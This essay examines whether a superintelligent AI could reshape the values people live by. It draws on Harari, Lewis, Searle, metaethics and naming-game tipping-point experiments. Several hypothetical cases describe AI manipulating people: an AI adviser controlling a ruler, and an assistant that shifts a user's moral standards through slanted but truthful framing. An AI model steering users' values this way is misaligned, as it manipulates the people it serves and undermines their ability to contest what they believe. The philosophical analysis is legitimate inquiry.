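# Could a superintelligent system shape the values and meanings people live by?

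## What is the worry about living inside stories we do not understand?

People live by values, conventions, myths and institutions that they create and maintain together, mostly by talking and writing to one another. Nations, currencies, religions and legal codes all depend on large numbers of people treating certain accounts of the world as binding. Until recently, only humans could take part in this process. AI systems now write and converse fluently, and some writers ask whether these systems, and eventually one far more intelligent than any person, could shape people's values so deeply that people would live by frameworks they could neither understand nor change.

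The best-known form of the worry comes from Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Nexus*. He argues that large-scale cooperation depends on shared stories. Stories are made of language, which AI can now produce.

The worry rests mostly on the claim that shared stories let large numbers of strangers cooperate. Speaking to Gardels in 2024, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari pointed out that the most common portrait in history is the face of Jesus, yet nobody knows what Jesus looked like. The story and the image have united billions of people over nearly 2,000 years, and have moved them to found hospitals and launch crusades. His other example is the atom bomb, which a physicist cannot build alone, even if she knows all the physics. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, and an ideology gets those millions of strangers to work on the same project.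 Harari added that the people who know the physics usually take orders from the people who know the ideology, and gave Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union as examples.

### How the argument changed between 2023 and 2026

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), Harari called language civilisation's operating system because many of the things people organise their lives around exist only through what people say and write about them. People created human rights, for example, by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money exists only as digital records, and it has value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. The printing press and the radio spread ideas that humans had already had, whereas a machine that composes its own stories, laws and scriptures adds new ones. Harari expected AI to imitate human models at first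 and then depart from them, until people might find themselves "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

Harari described two routes by which this could happen. The first is intimacy with chatbots. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was more interested that someone had risked a lucrative job for a chatbot. The second route is reliance on a single adviser, an "oracle" that people ask for news, shopping advice and eventually opinions. In 2023 these were forecasts illustrated by an anecdote, and one engineer's case cannot show how common such attachment is.

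In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, Harari put more weight on decisions. He told Gardels that a person who owns a printing press decides what to print, whereas AI systems in banks, companies and universities have begun to decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. He called these systems "AI bureaucrats" and compared them to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is stronger than any lion inside a legal system because the lawyer knows how to press its levers. Harari also called the AI of that time narrow "idiots" without general intelligence. That description no longer fits current models, but the comparison still applies, since a more general system inside a bank or a court would have more levers within reach.

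Harari put the worry most boldly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He predicted that AI will take over anything made of words, including law, books, and religions that rest on a text, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He used Judaism as his test case because it gives final authority to words in books, more words than any human can read and remember. He also said that all verbal thoughts used to originate with some human being, but that "soon most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine".

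The inference about law is too quick. A statute consists of words, but it binds people because judges, police and citizens treat it as law, and a better statute written by a machine has no force until they do. Skill with language lets a system take part in making law and religion, but it would control the outcome only if people accepted what it offered. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who moderated the session, raised a related doubt. People still watch Olympic sprinters even though cars are faster, so readers may go on preferring human authors. Harari replied with the example of an investor who sympathises with a human adviser but follows an AI adviser whose advice is better. Both could be right, since someone might buy only novels written by humans and still take their idea of a good career from an AI assistant.

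At Davos, Harari also gave the example of a horse, which can see one human hand another a few shiny coins for it but cannot grasp what money is. He suggested that people could be in the same position with finance within ten years, if AI systems create financial devices too complex for any human brain. The 2023 essay described people trapped behind a curtain of illusions without noticing the curtain. Those people do not know where their beliefs come from, whereas the horse would not understand money even if someone explained its whole origin. People can therefore fail to understand a framework's origin or its content, and a label that reads "written by AI" helps only with the origin.

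For the rest of 2026 Harari held to the distinction between tools and agents. In July he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that "an agent is an entity that makes decisions", and cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world Go champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. In October, in a London conversation that appears in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he urged companies and governments to use existing AI in medicine and transport and to stop racing towards superintelligence, which he did not define. He said that people are still in control, but that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. That generalisation is too strong, since the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* can make infected rodents less afraid of cats, but such exceptions are not much comfort. In November, in a conversation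 for The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, discussed whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

### Values, stories and machines

Harari moves freely between opinions, worldviews, culture and identity, but the argument needs more precise terms. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is good, right or worth pursuing. A preference is a ranking of particular options, and it may or may not express a value. Someone who takes the train instead of the plane may care about the climate or may just hate airports. An AI system that gets people to book more trains has changed their choices, perhaps without changing their values.

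Meaning here is the significance that a life, an act or a thing has for people. Two people can walk the same road to Santiago, one on a pilgrimage and the other on holiday, and the walk means different things to them. A shared story is an account of the world that many people use to explain and justify how they live. It can be an accurate history of a revolution or a legend. A myth is a shared story about origins or ultimate purposes.

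A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Engineers call such a system an agent when it acts over many steps, for instance by searching, writing and running programs until it has finished a task. Harari uses the word more broadly, to include even the algorithm that picks the next video on a website. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which must include understanding and influencing people.

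In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*. No system yet meets the definition of superintelligence. In November the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work.

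### The argument in five premises

Freed from Harari's examples, the worry comes to this:

1. What people value and find meaningful depends on shared stories, conventions and institutions.
2. Participants make these, and keep them up, by interacting with one another.
3. AI systems are becoming participants, and a superintelligent one could be the most influential of all.
4. What it contributed could be beyond human understanding.
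5. It is bad to live by values that one cannot interpret or contest.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligent system could bring people to live by values they can't interpret or contest, and that would be bad. Premises 3 and 4 are only about what could happen, so the conclusion is too, and the argument doesn't establish how likely this is.

Premises 1 and 2 are about human society, and their truth does not depend on computers. A convention, in premise 1, is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another pattern would have served as well. Driving on the left is the standard example. Harari tends to call such things fictions, a label that many philosophers reject, but the premise does not need it. The word "depends" does need care, because hunger, pain and the love of one's children presumably do not depend on stories, although people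 learn from stories what to do about them. The argument does not apply to whatever people value without the help of shared stories. Harari left room for such things at Davos, where he said that humanity's place in a world of machine-made words would depend on the weight people give to non-verbal feelings and to wisdom that words cannot express.

Premise 3 combines the observation that AI systems take part in conversations with the forecast that a superintelligent one could outweigh every other participant. The forecast rests partly on the definition of superintelligence, which includes skill at influencing people, and partly on the assumption that people would listen. It does not require the system to understand or feel anything, because a sentence that nobody meant can still change a reader who takes it seriously. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of the book, Robinson calls the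 output of AI a simulation of thought and denies that it is thinking in the human sense. Harari told the Davos audience that there is no evidence that AI systems feel anything.

People can follow a simple rule without understanding the reasons behind it. A child can follow the rule "Take the option the system recommends", even though the grounds for each recommendation might be beyond everyone. This limits the objection to premise 4 that people can live only by rules simple enough for them to grasp. The objection works against rules whose content is too complex, but not against simple rules with obscure reasons.

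Premise 5 is the one value judgement in the list, and Harari supports it mostly with images: Descartes' malicious demon, the prisoners in Plato's cave, and Maya, the world of illusions in Buddhist and Hindu thought. These images are a problem for him, because if the sages were right about Maya, people have always lived inside illusions, and AI would only change who composes them. Harari concedes that humans have lived inside the dreams of other humans for millennia. The IMF podcast *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* raises the question of what happens once humans "no longer hold the pen", but most humans never held it, since priests, kings and publishers wrote the stories.

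So the problem must be something other than living by a story one did not write. In remarks to Gardels about democracy, Harari calls elections, courts and free media "self-correcting mechanisms", ways for people to find and undo the mistakes of those in power. This suggests that the thing to protect is contestability, meaning that people have practical means to question, reject and change the framework they live by.

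### Steering and drift

The worry has three versions, because the premises leave open who aims at the change in values, or whether anyone does. An AI system could steer people's values, meaning change them in a direction it aims at. A person could also do the steering. Or shared values could drift, meaning change in a way that no person or system aims at.

An AI system might steer people on purpose. Harari's example is a dictator who brings an AI adviser into the palace. Concubines, eunuchs and counsellors have always known how to manipulate a paranoid ruler, he told Gardels, and whoever controls the ruler controls the empire. This version of the worry assumes the most about the AI, which must have aims of its own and the skill to pursue them.

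People might also use AI to steer what others value. An AI that follows instructions would be enough for this, even without superintelligence. A government, company or sect that can adjust what a popular assistant says has a motive and a means. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Harari whether people would misuse AI or AI would do the misusing. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, Harari answered that it would be people at first and the AI itself later "if we are not careful".

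The best example of drift comes from Harari, though he presents it as an early case of AI acting as an agent. Social media companies set their algorithms the goal of keeping users on the site, and the algorithms promoted hate, fear and greed because these hold attention. Nobody was trying to shape what users would come to value, so if users' values did change, that was drift. But Harari moves from captured attention to endangered democracy without measuring either. Drift might also happen through cultural selection, as the stories that spread best through AI systems crowd out the rest.

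The versions call for different remedies. Harari's first proposal in 2023 was a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. This would hamper a propagandist with many disguised bots, but it would do nothing about drift among people who already know they are talking to a machine. Keeping a superintelligent system under control guards against steering by the system, but it also gives whoever controls it a stronger tool for steering people. Drift can also become steering, as when a company notices that its assistant is shifting users' values and lets it continue because the shift is profitable.

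### Changed values without false beliefs

The worry is broader than a worry about lies, but this is easy to miss because Harari's demon and cave both show people who have the facts wrong. An invented case illustrates the difference.

Ana believes that children owe their parents care at home, and that a daughter who pays strangers to provide it has failed. When her father falls ill, she begins talking to an AI assistant, and does so most evenings for three years. Everything it tells her is true, including what a nursing home costs, how the illness will progress, how often home carers fall ill themselves, and how many old people would rather stay where they are. But its choice of words favours one view of her situation. It describes her evenings as a load, asks whether the arrangement is sustainable, and congratulates her on setting boundaries. By the end, Ana thinks that nobody owes care they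 did not agree to give, and she sees her sister, who still holds the old view, as someone who never learned to look after herself.

Ana's conversations with the assistant contain no factual errors, and she has no false beliefs about the illness, the money or the assistant, which she has always known to be a machine. But her standard for a good daughter has changed. If a few million families have similar conversations, what children owe their parents changes for the whole society, and her sister has to start justifying herself. The new standard may be better than the old one. Ana can also fully understand it, so her case does not illustrate premise 4, the claim that AI might contribute something beyond human understanding.

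Any of the three versions could explain it, and Ana would have read the same sentences in each case. The assistant might aim to loosen family ties. A chain of nursing homes might have paid the developer to include the vocabulary. Or users might have rated talk of boundaries highly, and training on those ratings produced more of it, without anyone considering the effect on daughters.

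## Is meaning really something people make together?

Ana's conversations with the assistant changed her standard for a good daughter, but it is less clear whether they changed what a good daughter is. If people make such standards together, a few million people changing their minds could change the standard itself. Otherwise, Ana and everyone who agrees with her may have become mistaken about it. Premises 1 and 2 don't settle this, because they cover both things people plainly make, such as money, and things people may only discover, such as the worth of a friend.

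### How a convention holds

The American philosopher David Lewis worked out how people can make something together without planning to. His book *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems, situations where people do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants. Neither cares which they choose, as long as the other is there.

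| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Suppose A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability *p*. Then A expects a payoff of *p* at Luigi's and 1 − *p* at Fabio's, so A should choose Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half. B reasons about A in the same way. If they have met at Luigi's every Friday for a year, *p* is close to 1 for both of them, and each goes there because they expect the other to.

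Now suppose Fabio's hires a better cook, so that meeting there is worth 2 to each of them. A should still choose Luigi's if *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. After a year of Fridays, *p* is above that, so both keep eating the worse dinner even though each is choosing rationally. A friend they both trust could get them to switch without changing their taste in food, by telling each of them that the other is going to Fabio's this week.

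Lewis called a regularity a convention when everyone in a population follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Some other regularity must also have been able to work in the same way. He also required that people's preferences roughly agree, and that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention can arise without anyone proposing it. In David Hume's example, two men in a rowing boat fall into a common stroke without any agreement. Bertrand Russell joked that language can hardly have begun with a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders". According to Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention*, language was the case Lewis cared about most, because he wanted to explain how people know what words mean.

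Almost every part of this definition has critics. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still as conventional as any other, so people can follow a convention without realising that it is one. Margaret Gilbert objected that Lewis's definition leaves out the sense that people ought to do something. For example, people may agree that one ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party even when hardly anyone does. Lewis had expected something like this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people see that others are counting on them and disapprove of anyone who lets the others down. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough for a definition. But the tendency matters more than the definition for the question of shaping values, because it means that an arbitrary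 habit can become a standard by which people judge each other.

A rule can last even though some people do badly out of it. Robert Sugden gives the example of the rule that whoever already holds a thing keeps it. Each person might prefer that others always gave way, but challenging the holder can leave a person worse off than going without the thing.

### How a piece of paper becomes money

Unlike a dinner habit, a banknote gives people rights. The American philosopher John Searle explained the difference with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-euro note (Y) in the eurozone (C). Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* contrasts this with objects such as a pocket knife, which cuts because of its shape, even if nobody agrees that it is a knife. A note pays for lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Facts that hold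 only because of such acceptance are called institutional facts.

Acceptance brings rights and duties, and Searle thinks these hold societies together. If he has promised to give a talk, he has a reason to get out of bed even when he would rather stay there. Such reasons don't depend on what a person wants at the time. Someone who changed an institution would be changing these reasons too.

The formula also applies to its own results. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. Searle saw no limit to this stacking except "human exhaustion and inability to understand complexity". A machine that does not tire could add more layers. Harari's worry about finance beyond human understanding fits this account, since people might accept a general rule, such as "whatever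 the clearing system lists as paid is paid", and never follow the layers above it.

The best support for Premise 2 is Searle's work on language. He argues that people create institutional facts by representing them as already true. For example, the person chairing a meeting adjourns it by announcing that it is adjourned. People then maintain these facts through ordinary talk that takes them for granted. The Russian revolutionaries wanted everybody to say "comrade" because the old forms of address sustained the old ranks. On this account, whoever does a lot of a society's everyday talking helps maintain its institutions.

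Money is still real. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, explains that Searle separates two senses of "subjective". Prices are subjective in the sense that they would not exist without people. But they are not subjective in the sense of being a matter of taste, as "gold is more beautiful than copper" is, because anyone who denies that copper is cheaper than gold is mistaken.

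Philosophers disagree about whether institutions need what Searle calls collective acceptance. Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks think it is enough to have rules that solve coordination problems, much as Lewis's conventions do. Searle answers that two people rowing in time have solved a coordination problem without creating an institution. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, denies that money in general is a convention in Lewis's sense but treats particular currencies differently. That seems sensible, because a town could get by as well with francs as with euros, but would do worse with no money. Whoever is right, a currency collapses if enough people stop accepting it.

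### How the makers lose sight of what they made

The discussion so far has been about adults who could, in principle, change their minds. The sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966), in *The Social Construction of Reality*, asked what happens when adults have children. They described a three-step cycle. People first create a way of doing things. They then come to face it as a fact outside any one person's control. Finally, new members absorb it as they grow up, and it shapes them.

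Suppose two castaways settle into a routine in which she cooks and he fetches water. They remember how it started and know that they could swap. Once they have children to teach, "There we go again" becomes, in Berger and Luckmann's phrases, "This is how these things are done", and saying so to the children strengthens the parents' own belief in it. The children had no part in starting the routine, so they take it as given, like the weather, and can't see where some of it came from or what it is for. A small child even thinks that a thing's name is part of the thing.

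So even without machines, one generation is enough for people to be living by arrangements whose origin they cannot see. Berger and Luckmann still thought that people could potentially understand the social world in a way they cannot understand nature, because humans produced it. An adult who wonders about an old custom can try to work out what its makers wanted. Premise 4 threatens this assumption. If part of a custom came from a system whose reasoning no human can follow, knowing what people are like would help much less in understanding that custom.

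The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor added that people also share a loose picture of how they fit together, mostly without putting it into a theory, which he calls a social imaginary (*Modern Social Imaginaries*, 2003). It includes the "expectations that are normally met" and the deeper ideas about right and wrong behind them, according to the definition quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *Social Economy* (2017). Taylor's main example is the West's shift from picturing society as a sacred hierarchy to picturing it largely as an economy. Such a picture is harder to contest than a law because it has no text to repeal.

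### Is money a fiction?

Harari groups conventions, institutions and myths together. In *Sapiens* he wrote that Armand Peugeot created his car company much as priests and sorcerers created gods, with a lawyer's document in place of the spell. In the IMF's *Humankind’s Comparative Advantage* (2024) he still called money "the most successful story ever told".

The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike objected in *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'* (2017) that Harari cannot tell a belief from a convention and treats whatever has no physical substance as fictional. By that test, Hallpike wrote, mathematics would be fiction too. The English philosopher Roger Scruton made a similar point in *The Turing Machine Speaks* (City Journal, 2019). A company can own property, owe money and commit crimes, and Scruton asked how Harari would distinguish it from Mr Pickwick, who can do these things only in a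 novel.

Hallpike was right that conventions differ from beliefs such as the belief in ghosts, but a better test of the difference is whether a claim would become true if everyone accepted it. He thought that people adopt conventions by a conscious collective decision, but Lewis's account shows that many conventions, such as the English language, begin without one. If everyone in the eurozone accepts a kind of note as money, it is money, but if everyone on an island accepts that the volcano erupts when a god is angry, there may still be no such god. Forgery is not a counterexample, because a town that accepts a perfect fake as a dollar bill is wrong about who printed it, not about what dollars are.

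In a passage of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that Scroll.in published, Harari grants that believing in the dollar only requires believing that other people believe in it. But he says that people usually forget this and see the bill as valuable in itself. He writes that a brain scan of someone shown a suitcase full of hundred-dollar bills would show greed, with no sign of reflection on what other people believe.

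That may be good psychology, but someone greedy for the suitcase isn't making a mistake, because the money in it really would buy a house. When India's government announced in November 2016 that the two largest banknotes would stop being legal tender, people queued for hours to exchange them because they knew the paper wasn't valuable in itself. Religious belief doesn't depend on official support in the same way, and many Russian families kept their icons through decades of official atheism.

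Harari could make a stronger case from the way institutions depend on myths. It is an institutional fact that a man is king, but his subjects may accept him because of a further belief, possibly a false one, that God chose him. If they stop believing it, they may stop accepting him as king. People can accept a passport without believing any myth, but their willingness to die for the country that issued it may depend on a legend of common ancestors.

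Premise 1 doesn't assume that conventions are fictions, so distinguishing the two doesn't affect it. The distinction does weaken Harari's picture of people trapped behind a curtain of illusions, because an AI system could change a society's conventions, like Ana's standard, without deceiving anyone.

Whether a shared meaning is a myth or a convention also affects what people could do about it. Exposing a myth as false may weaken it, but exposing a convention as arbitrary achieves very little, because people can know this and still have no practical way to leave the convention on their own. Everyone who drives on the left already knows that the right would have worked too. When Sweden switched sides in 1967, it had to move every driver in the country on the same morning.

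### From making institutions to making values

In *Sapiens*, Harari extends his account of money to morality, claiming that human rights and justice do not exist outside the common imagination of human beings. Collins, in *Sapiens by Yuval Noah Harari*, replies that this leaves Harari with no ground for his warnings about nationalism or about companies that control people's data. The same objection would apply to premise 5, which calls it bad to live by values one cannot interpret or contest. Collins overstates the point, because someone who thinks all values are local can still criticise nationalism by standards the audience shares. But he is right that Harari has not argued for the move from money to morality.

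Nothing in Lewis or Searle implies that collective acceptance makes a practice right. Where slavery was legal, courts, owners and buyers accepted that certain people counted as property, which fits Searle's formula. Their acceptance made it true that one man legally owned another, but almost everyone now thinks it did not make owning him morally acceptable.

Searle treated a human right as an unusual kind of institutional fact, in which simply being human counts as having the right. But he acknowledged that justifying such a right also requires a theory of human nature and a theory of what is valuable. The theory of value is needed because violence may come as naturally to people as speech, yet nobody infers a right to be violent. An account of how people create rights therefore leaves open which rights are worth creating.

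### What could an outside influence change?

Imagine an island where people used to think that a decent person hides a friend from the harbour police, at least over a minor offence. Over thirty years, an adviser everyone trusts leads them to value obedience above friendship. The adviser could be a priesthood, a ministry or a machine. Tomas now reports his oldest friend, Marek, for fishing out of season, and almost everyone on the island admires him for it, including Marek. Only Vera, who is eighty, thinks it shameful. Real governments have tried to bring about similar changes. Soviet schools taught children to admire Pavlik Morozov, a boy said to have denounced his own father, in an official story that was largely invented.

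Part of the change is real on any theory of value, because the islanders have new conventions and conventions affect what an act means. Once everybody expects friends to report each other, Tomas no longer betrays Marek's trust by reporting him, because Marek never relied on his silence. The philosophical dispute is about whether obedience has actually become more valuable than friendship.

Moral realists think that some things are valuable whatever anyone believes about them. On their view, the adviser has changed the islanders' beliefs about value and how they live, but not what is valuable. If friendship outranked obedience before the adviser came, it still does, and Vera is the only one who is right about it.

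This lets realists simply object that the adviser led people into error. They have more trouble explaining how Vera could know that she isn't the one in error. The American philosopher Sharon Street raised a similar problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched independent truths about value. An adviser with its own purposes raises the same doubt about the islanders' new values, but Vera's parents had purposes too, so the doubt also applies to her values. Realists usually answer that people can correct inherited values by reasoning about them, but this helps Vera only if the adviser hasn't interfered with her reasoning.

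Constructivists think value arises from the standpoint of creatures who value things, rather than existing independently for people to discover. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* points out that this description is broad enough to fit several older theories too, and constructivists disagree a great deal about what the standpoint contains.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Kant, begins from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They then need a reason, which they find in some conception of who they are, such as a friend, a mother or a citizen. A person can give up any one of these roles but remains a creature who needs some such role in order to act. Korsgaard calls this the person's humanity, and concludes, in a line quoted by Philosophy News, that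 "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". She later argued in *Valuing Our Humanity* that people already express this value whenever they treat what is good for them as worth pursuing.

If Korsgaard is right, the adviser could really change many of the islanders' reasons by replacing the role of friend with the role of loyal subject, but it could not change the value of humanity. If the police began torturing the people they arrested, Tomas would violate one of his own commitments by handing Marek over, even if he felt proud of doing so. The weak point in this argument is the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing Marek's. Korsgaard argues that reasons are shared in the way word meanings are, and her critics reply that an egoist could consistently value only his own humanity.

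Street is also a constructivist, in the tradition of Hume, and she denies that valuing in itself commits anyone to much. She thinks that what is valuable for a person follows from that person's own values together with the facts. Philosophers often test this view on an imaginary Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent and who wants to torture people for fun. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture them.

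On her view, what has happened to Tomas depends on how thorough the adviser was. If he still sleeps badly, misses Marek's company and longs for one person who would never turn him in, then putting obedience first conflicts with the rest of what he values, and he is mistaken by his own standards. The adviser has changed only his beliefs about value. But if the adviser has removed those longings too, nothing else he values conflicts with putting obedience first, so obedience really has become more valuable for Tomas than friendship. Some philosophers will take that result as a reason to reject Street's theory.

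In this theory, value depends on each person's own standpoint, so friendship remains valuable for Vera whatever her neighbours think. People could therefore construct values without doing so together. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a view related to Street's, called contextual constructivism, and argues that it explains values better than either realism or Kantian constructivism.

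David Velleman, another American philosopher, gives the community the largest role. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013) he argued that reasons hold for the members of a community with a particular way of life, and that there is no neutral way to rank ways of life. On this view, the adviser has changed what is valuable for the islanders by changing their way of life, and Vera is loyal to a value whose community has disappeared. Velleman thinks there are limits to what a community can construct, because people who live together need to make sense to each other. That might eventually help Vera's side, since islanders who fear informers have good reason to hide their thoughts from each other.

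If Street or Velleman is right, nobody can object to a completed change of values by saying it made people wrong about what is valuable for them. Any objection would have to be about something else, such as the adviser's methods.

### Could Tomas's life be less meaningful than he thinks?

So far in this argument, "meaning" has referred to the significance that a life, an act or a thing has for people. Tomas's reports to the police have a great deal of meaning in this sense. Susan Wolf, an American philosopher, uses the word more strictly in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that a person's life is meaningful when they love things worth loving and actively engage with them. Worthwhile work that someone finds dreary doesn't meet this standard, and neither does devotion to a worthless pursuit.

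Wolf discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined kinder gods who inject Sisyphus with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Wolf accepts that this Sisyphus would feel better but denies that his life would become meaningful.

The islanders' adviser works much like the injection. It can make Tomas love serving the harbour police, but that does not make the service worth loving. It can also take meaning away without changing anything of worth. Tomas and Marek may still play cards every Thursday, but the friendship adds little to the meaning of Tomas's life if he no longer cares for it.

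Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what gives things their worth, but she doubts that agreement is enough, because if one person can be wrong about it, so can many. A follower of Street could accept Wolf's two conditions and still think that worth depends on people's values, in which case a thorough enough adviser could also change what has worth.

### What people cannot construct

Even Berger and Luckmann, whose title helped popularize the phrase "social construction", wrote that biology limits what people can produce. Pain is the clearest example. Larue notes that pain is subjective for Searle, in that it exists only if some creature feels it. But it doesn't depend on collective acceptance, and animals with no institutions feel it too. A society can teach boys to be proud of enduring a painful initiation, but it can't get them to accept that the knife doesn't hurt.

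Some social feeling also seems to come before stories. Hallpike cites Michael Tomasello's experiments, in which children between 14 and 18 months old spontaneously helped adult strangers who were having difficulty. Children that young can hardly have learned kindness from a national myth. But they had already spent a year or more with adults who encourage helpfulness, so the experiments can't rule out that upbringing contributed to the impulse.

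Despite their attachment to their children, parents can accept a great deal of separation before they resist it. In many Israeli kibbutzim, collective communities founded on socialist principles, children slept in communal houses instead of with their parents, partly because the founders wanted to weaken the family's influence. Parents who believed in the project kept this up for decades, but many mothers disliked it, and by the end of the 1990s nearly every kibbutz had let the children sleep at home. Financial trouble and declining commitment to socialism also contributed, so parental attachment may not explain the whole reversal.

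Infants die without care, so a community that stopped valuing it would not last long, whatever its members believed. Neither the islanders nor Ana's society faces such a limit. A society can survive with obedience ranked above friendship, and people have lived for centuries with very different ideas of what a grown daughter owes her father. Biology does little to settle what she owes him, so Ana's standard was probably one of the easier ones to change.

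## What happens to shared conventions when AI systems join the conversation?

Ana's standard for a good daughter could change across her whole society only if the change spread from person to person. Researchers often study how shared habits spread by using the naming game, in which players try to agree on what to call something. The computer scientist Luc Steels devised an early version for artificial agents in 1995. The game turns premise 2, that people make conventions by interacting with one another, into something anyone can check by hand. Researchers have since had language models play the game with each other and with people, which tests part of premise 3.

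### Agreement without a leader

The simplest version comes from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, by Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues. The players begin with no word for some object. At each step two of them meet at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer, and follow three rules:

1. The speaker says a word picked at random from the words they know, or invents one if they know none.
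2. If the hearer already knows the word, both players forget every other word for the object.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the hearer learns it and forgets nothing.

Suppose there are four players, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Their meetings might go as follows. The last four columns list the words each player knows after each step.

| Step | Speaker and hearer | Word | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
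|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada to Ben | dax (new) | dax | dax | none | none |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | wug (new) | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 | Dan to Ada | wug | dax, wug | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 5 | Cleo to Ada | dax | dax | dax | dax | wug |
| 6 | Ada to Dan | dax | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax |
| 7 | Ben to Dan | dax | dax | dax | dax | dax |

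After step 4 the two words are tied. Cleo knows both at step 5 and happens to say "dax". If she had said "wug", Ben would have been the odd one out and "wug" would probably have won. No player counts votes or knows what the whole group is doing, but after step 7 "dax" is the only word anyone can say.

Large groups also reach agreement. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes simulations with 2,000 players, who together invent about 1,000 words at the start. The words spread for a long time while hardly any meetings succeed, and then the players agree quite suddenly. The total number of meetings needed grows roughly as the number of players to the power 1.5, so when the population doubles, each player needs only about 1.4 times as many meetings.

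People playing a similar game also reach agreement. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, showed groups of 24 online volunteers a picture of a face. In each round, both members of a pair typed a name for the face. A match earned each of them 50 cents, and a mismatch cost each of them 25. In groups where any two players could be paired, everyone was using the same name by round 22, and a group of 96 took about as long. When each player could be paired only with the same four neighbours, different names took hold in different parts of the group, and the most popular one reached only about a third of the players.

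Real societies have neighbourhoods too, which is one reason dialects survive. An AI assistant that talks to people in every neighbourhood might weaken the boundaries between them, but I know of no experiment that has tested this.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Once everybody says "dax", nobody gains by saying anything else. But if enough players say "wug" no matter what they hear, they can still overturn the agreement. Researchers call these players a committed minority, and the share of the population they need to succeed is the tipping point.

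In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie and colleagues studied a two-word version, where the tipping point is about 10%. According to Baronchelli's survey *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the tipping point can range from 10 to 40% if players differ in how committed they are.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority must be to change a convention among people. They recruited 194 volunteers for ten online groups of 20 to 30, and let each group settle on a name for a face. Accomplices posing as ordinary players then all began typing a different name. By the end, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name in the five groups with fewer than 25% accomplices, compared with 72 to 100% in the five groups with 25 to 31%. In one matched pair of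 groups, a single extra accomplice made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in this experiment was somewhere between 21 and 25%.

A quarter of a group can change the name that the other three quarters use. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, each ordinary player says whichever name they heard most often in their last twelve meetings. If 15% of the population always says a new name, "Mary", a player has less than a one in a thousand chance of hearing it in at least seven of twelve meetings. At 25%, the chance is about one in seventy. The few players who switch then say "Mary" too, so everyone else hears it slightly more often and a few more switch. Below the tipping point, the players who switch go back to the old name before they have won over enough others.

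In this model, the tipping point is 24.2%, according to Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. It rises to 40% if players remember 100 meetings, and falls below 10% if they find the new name twice as attractive as the old one. Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which features of the population predicted the tipping point.

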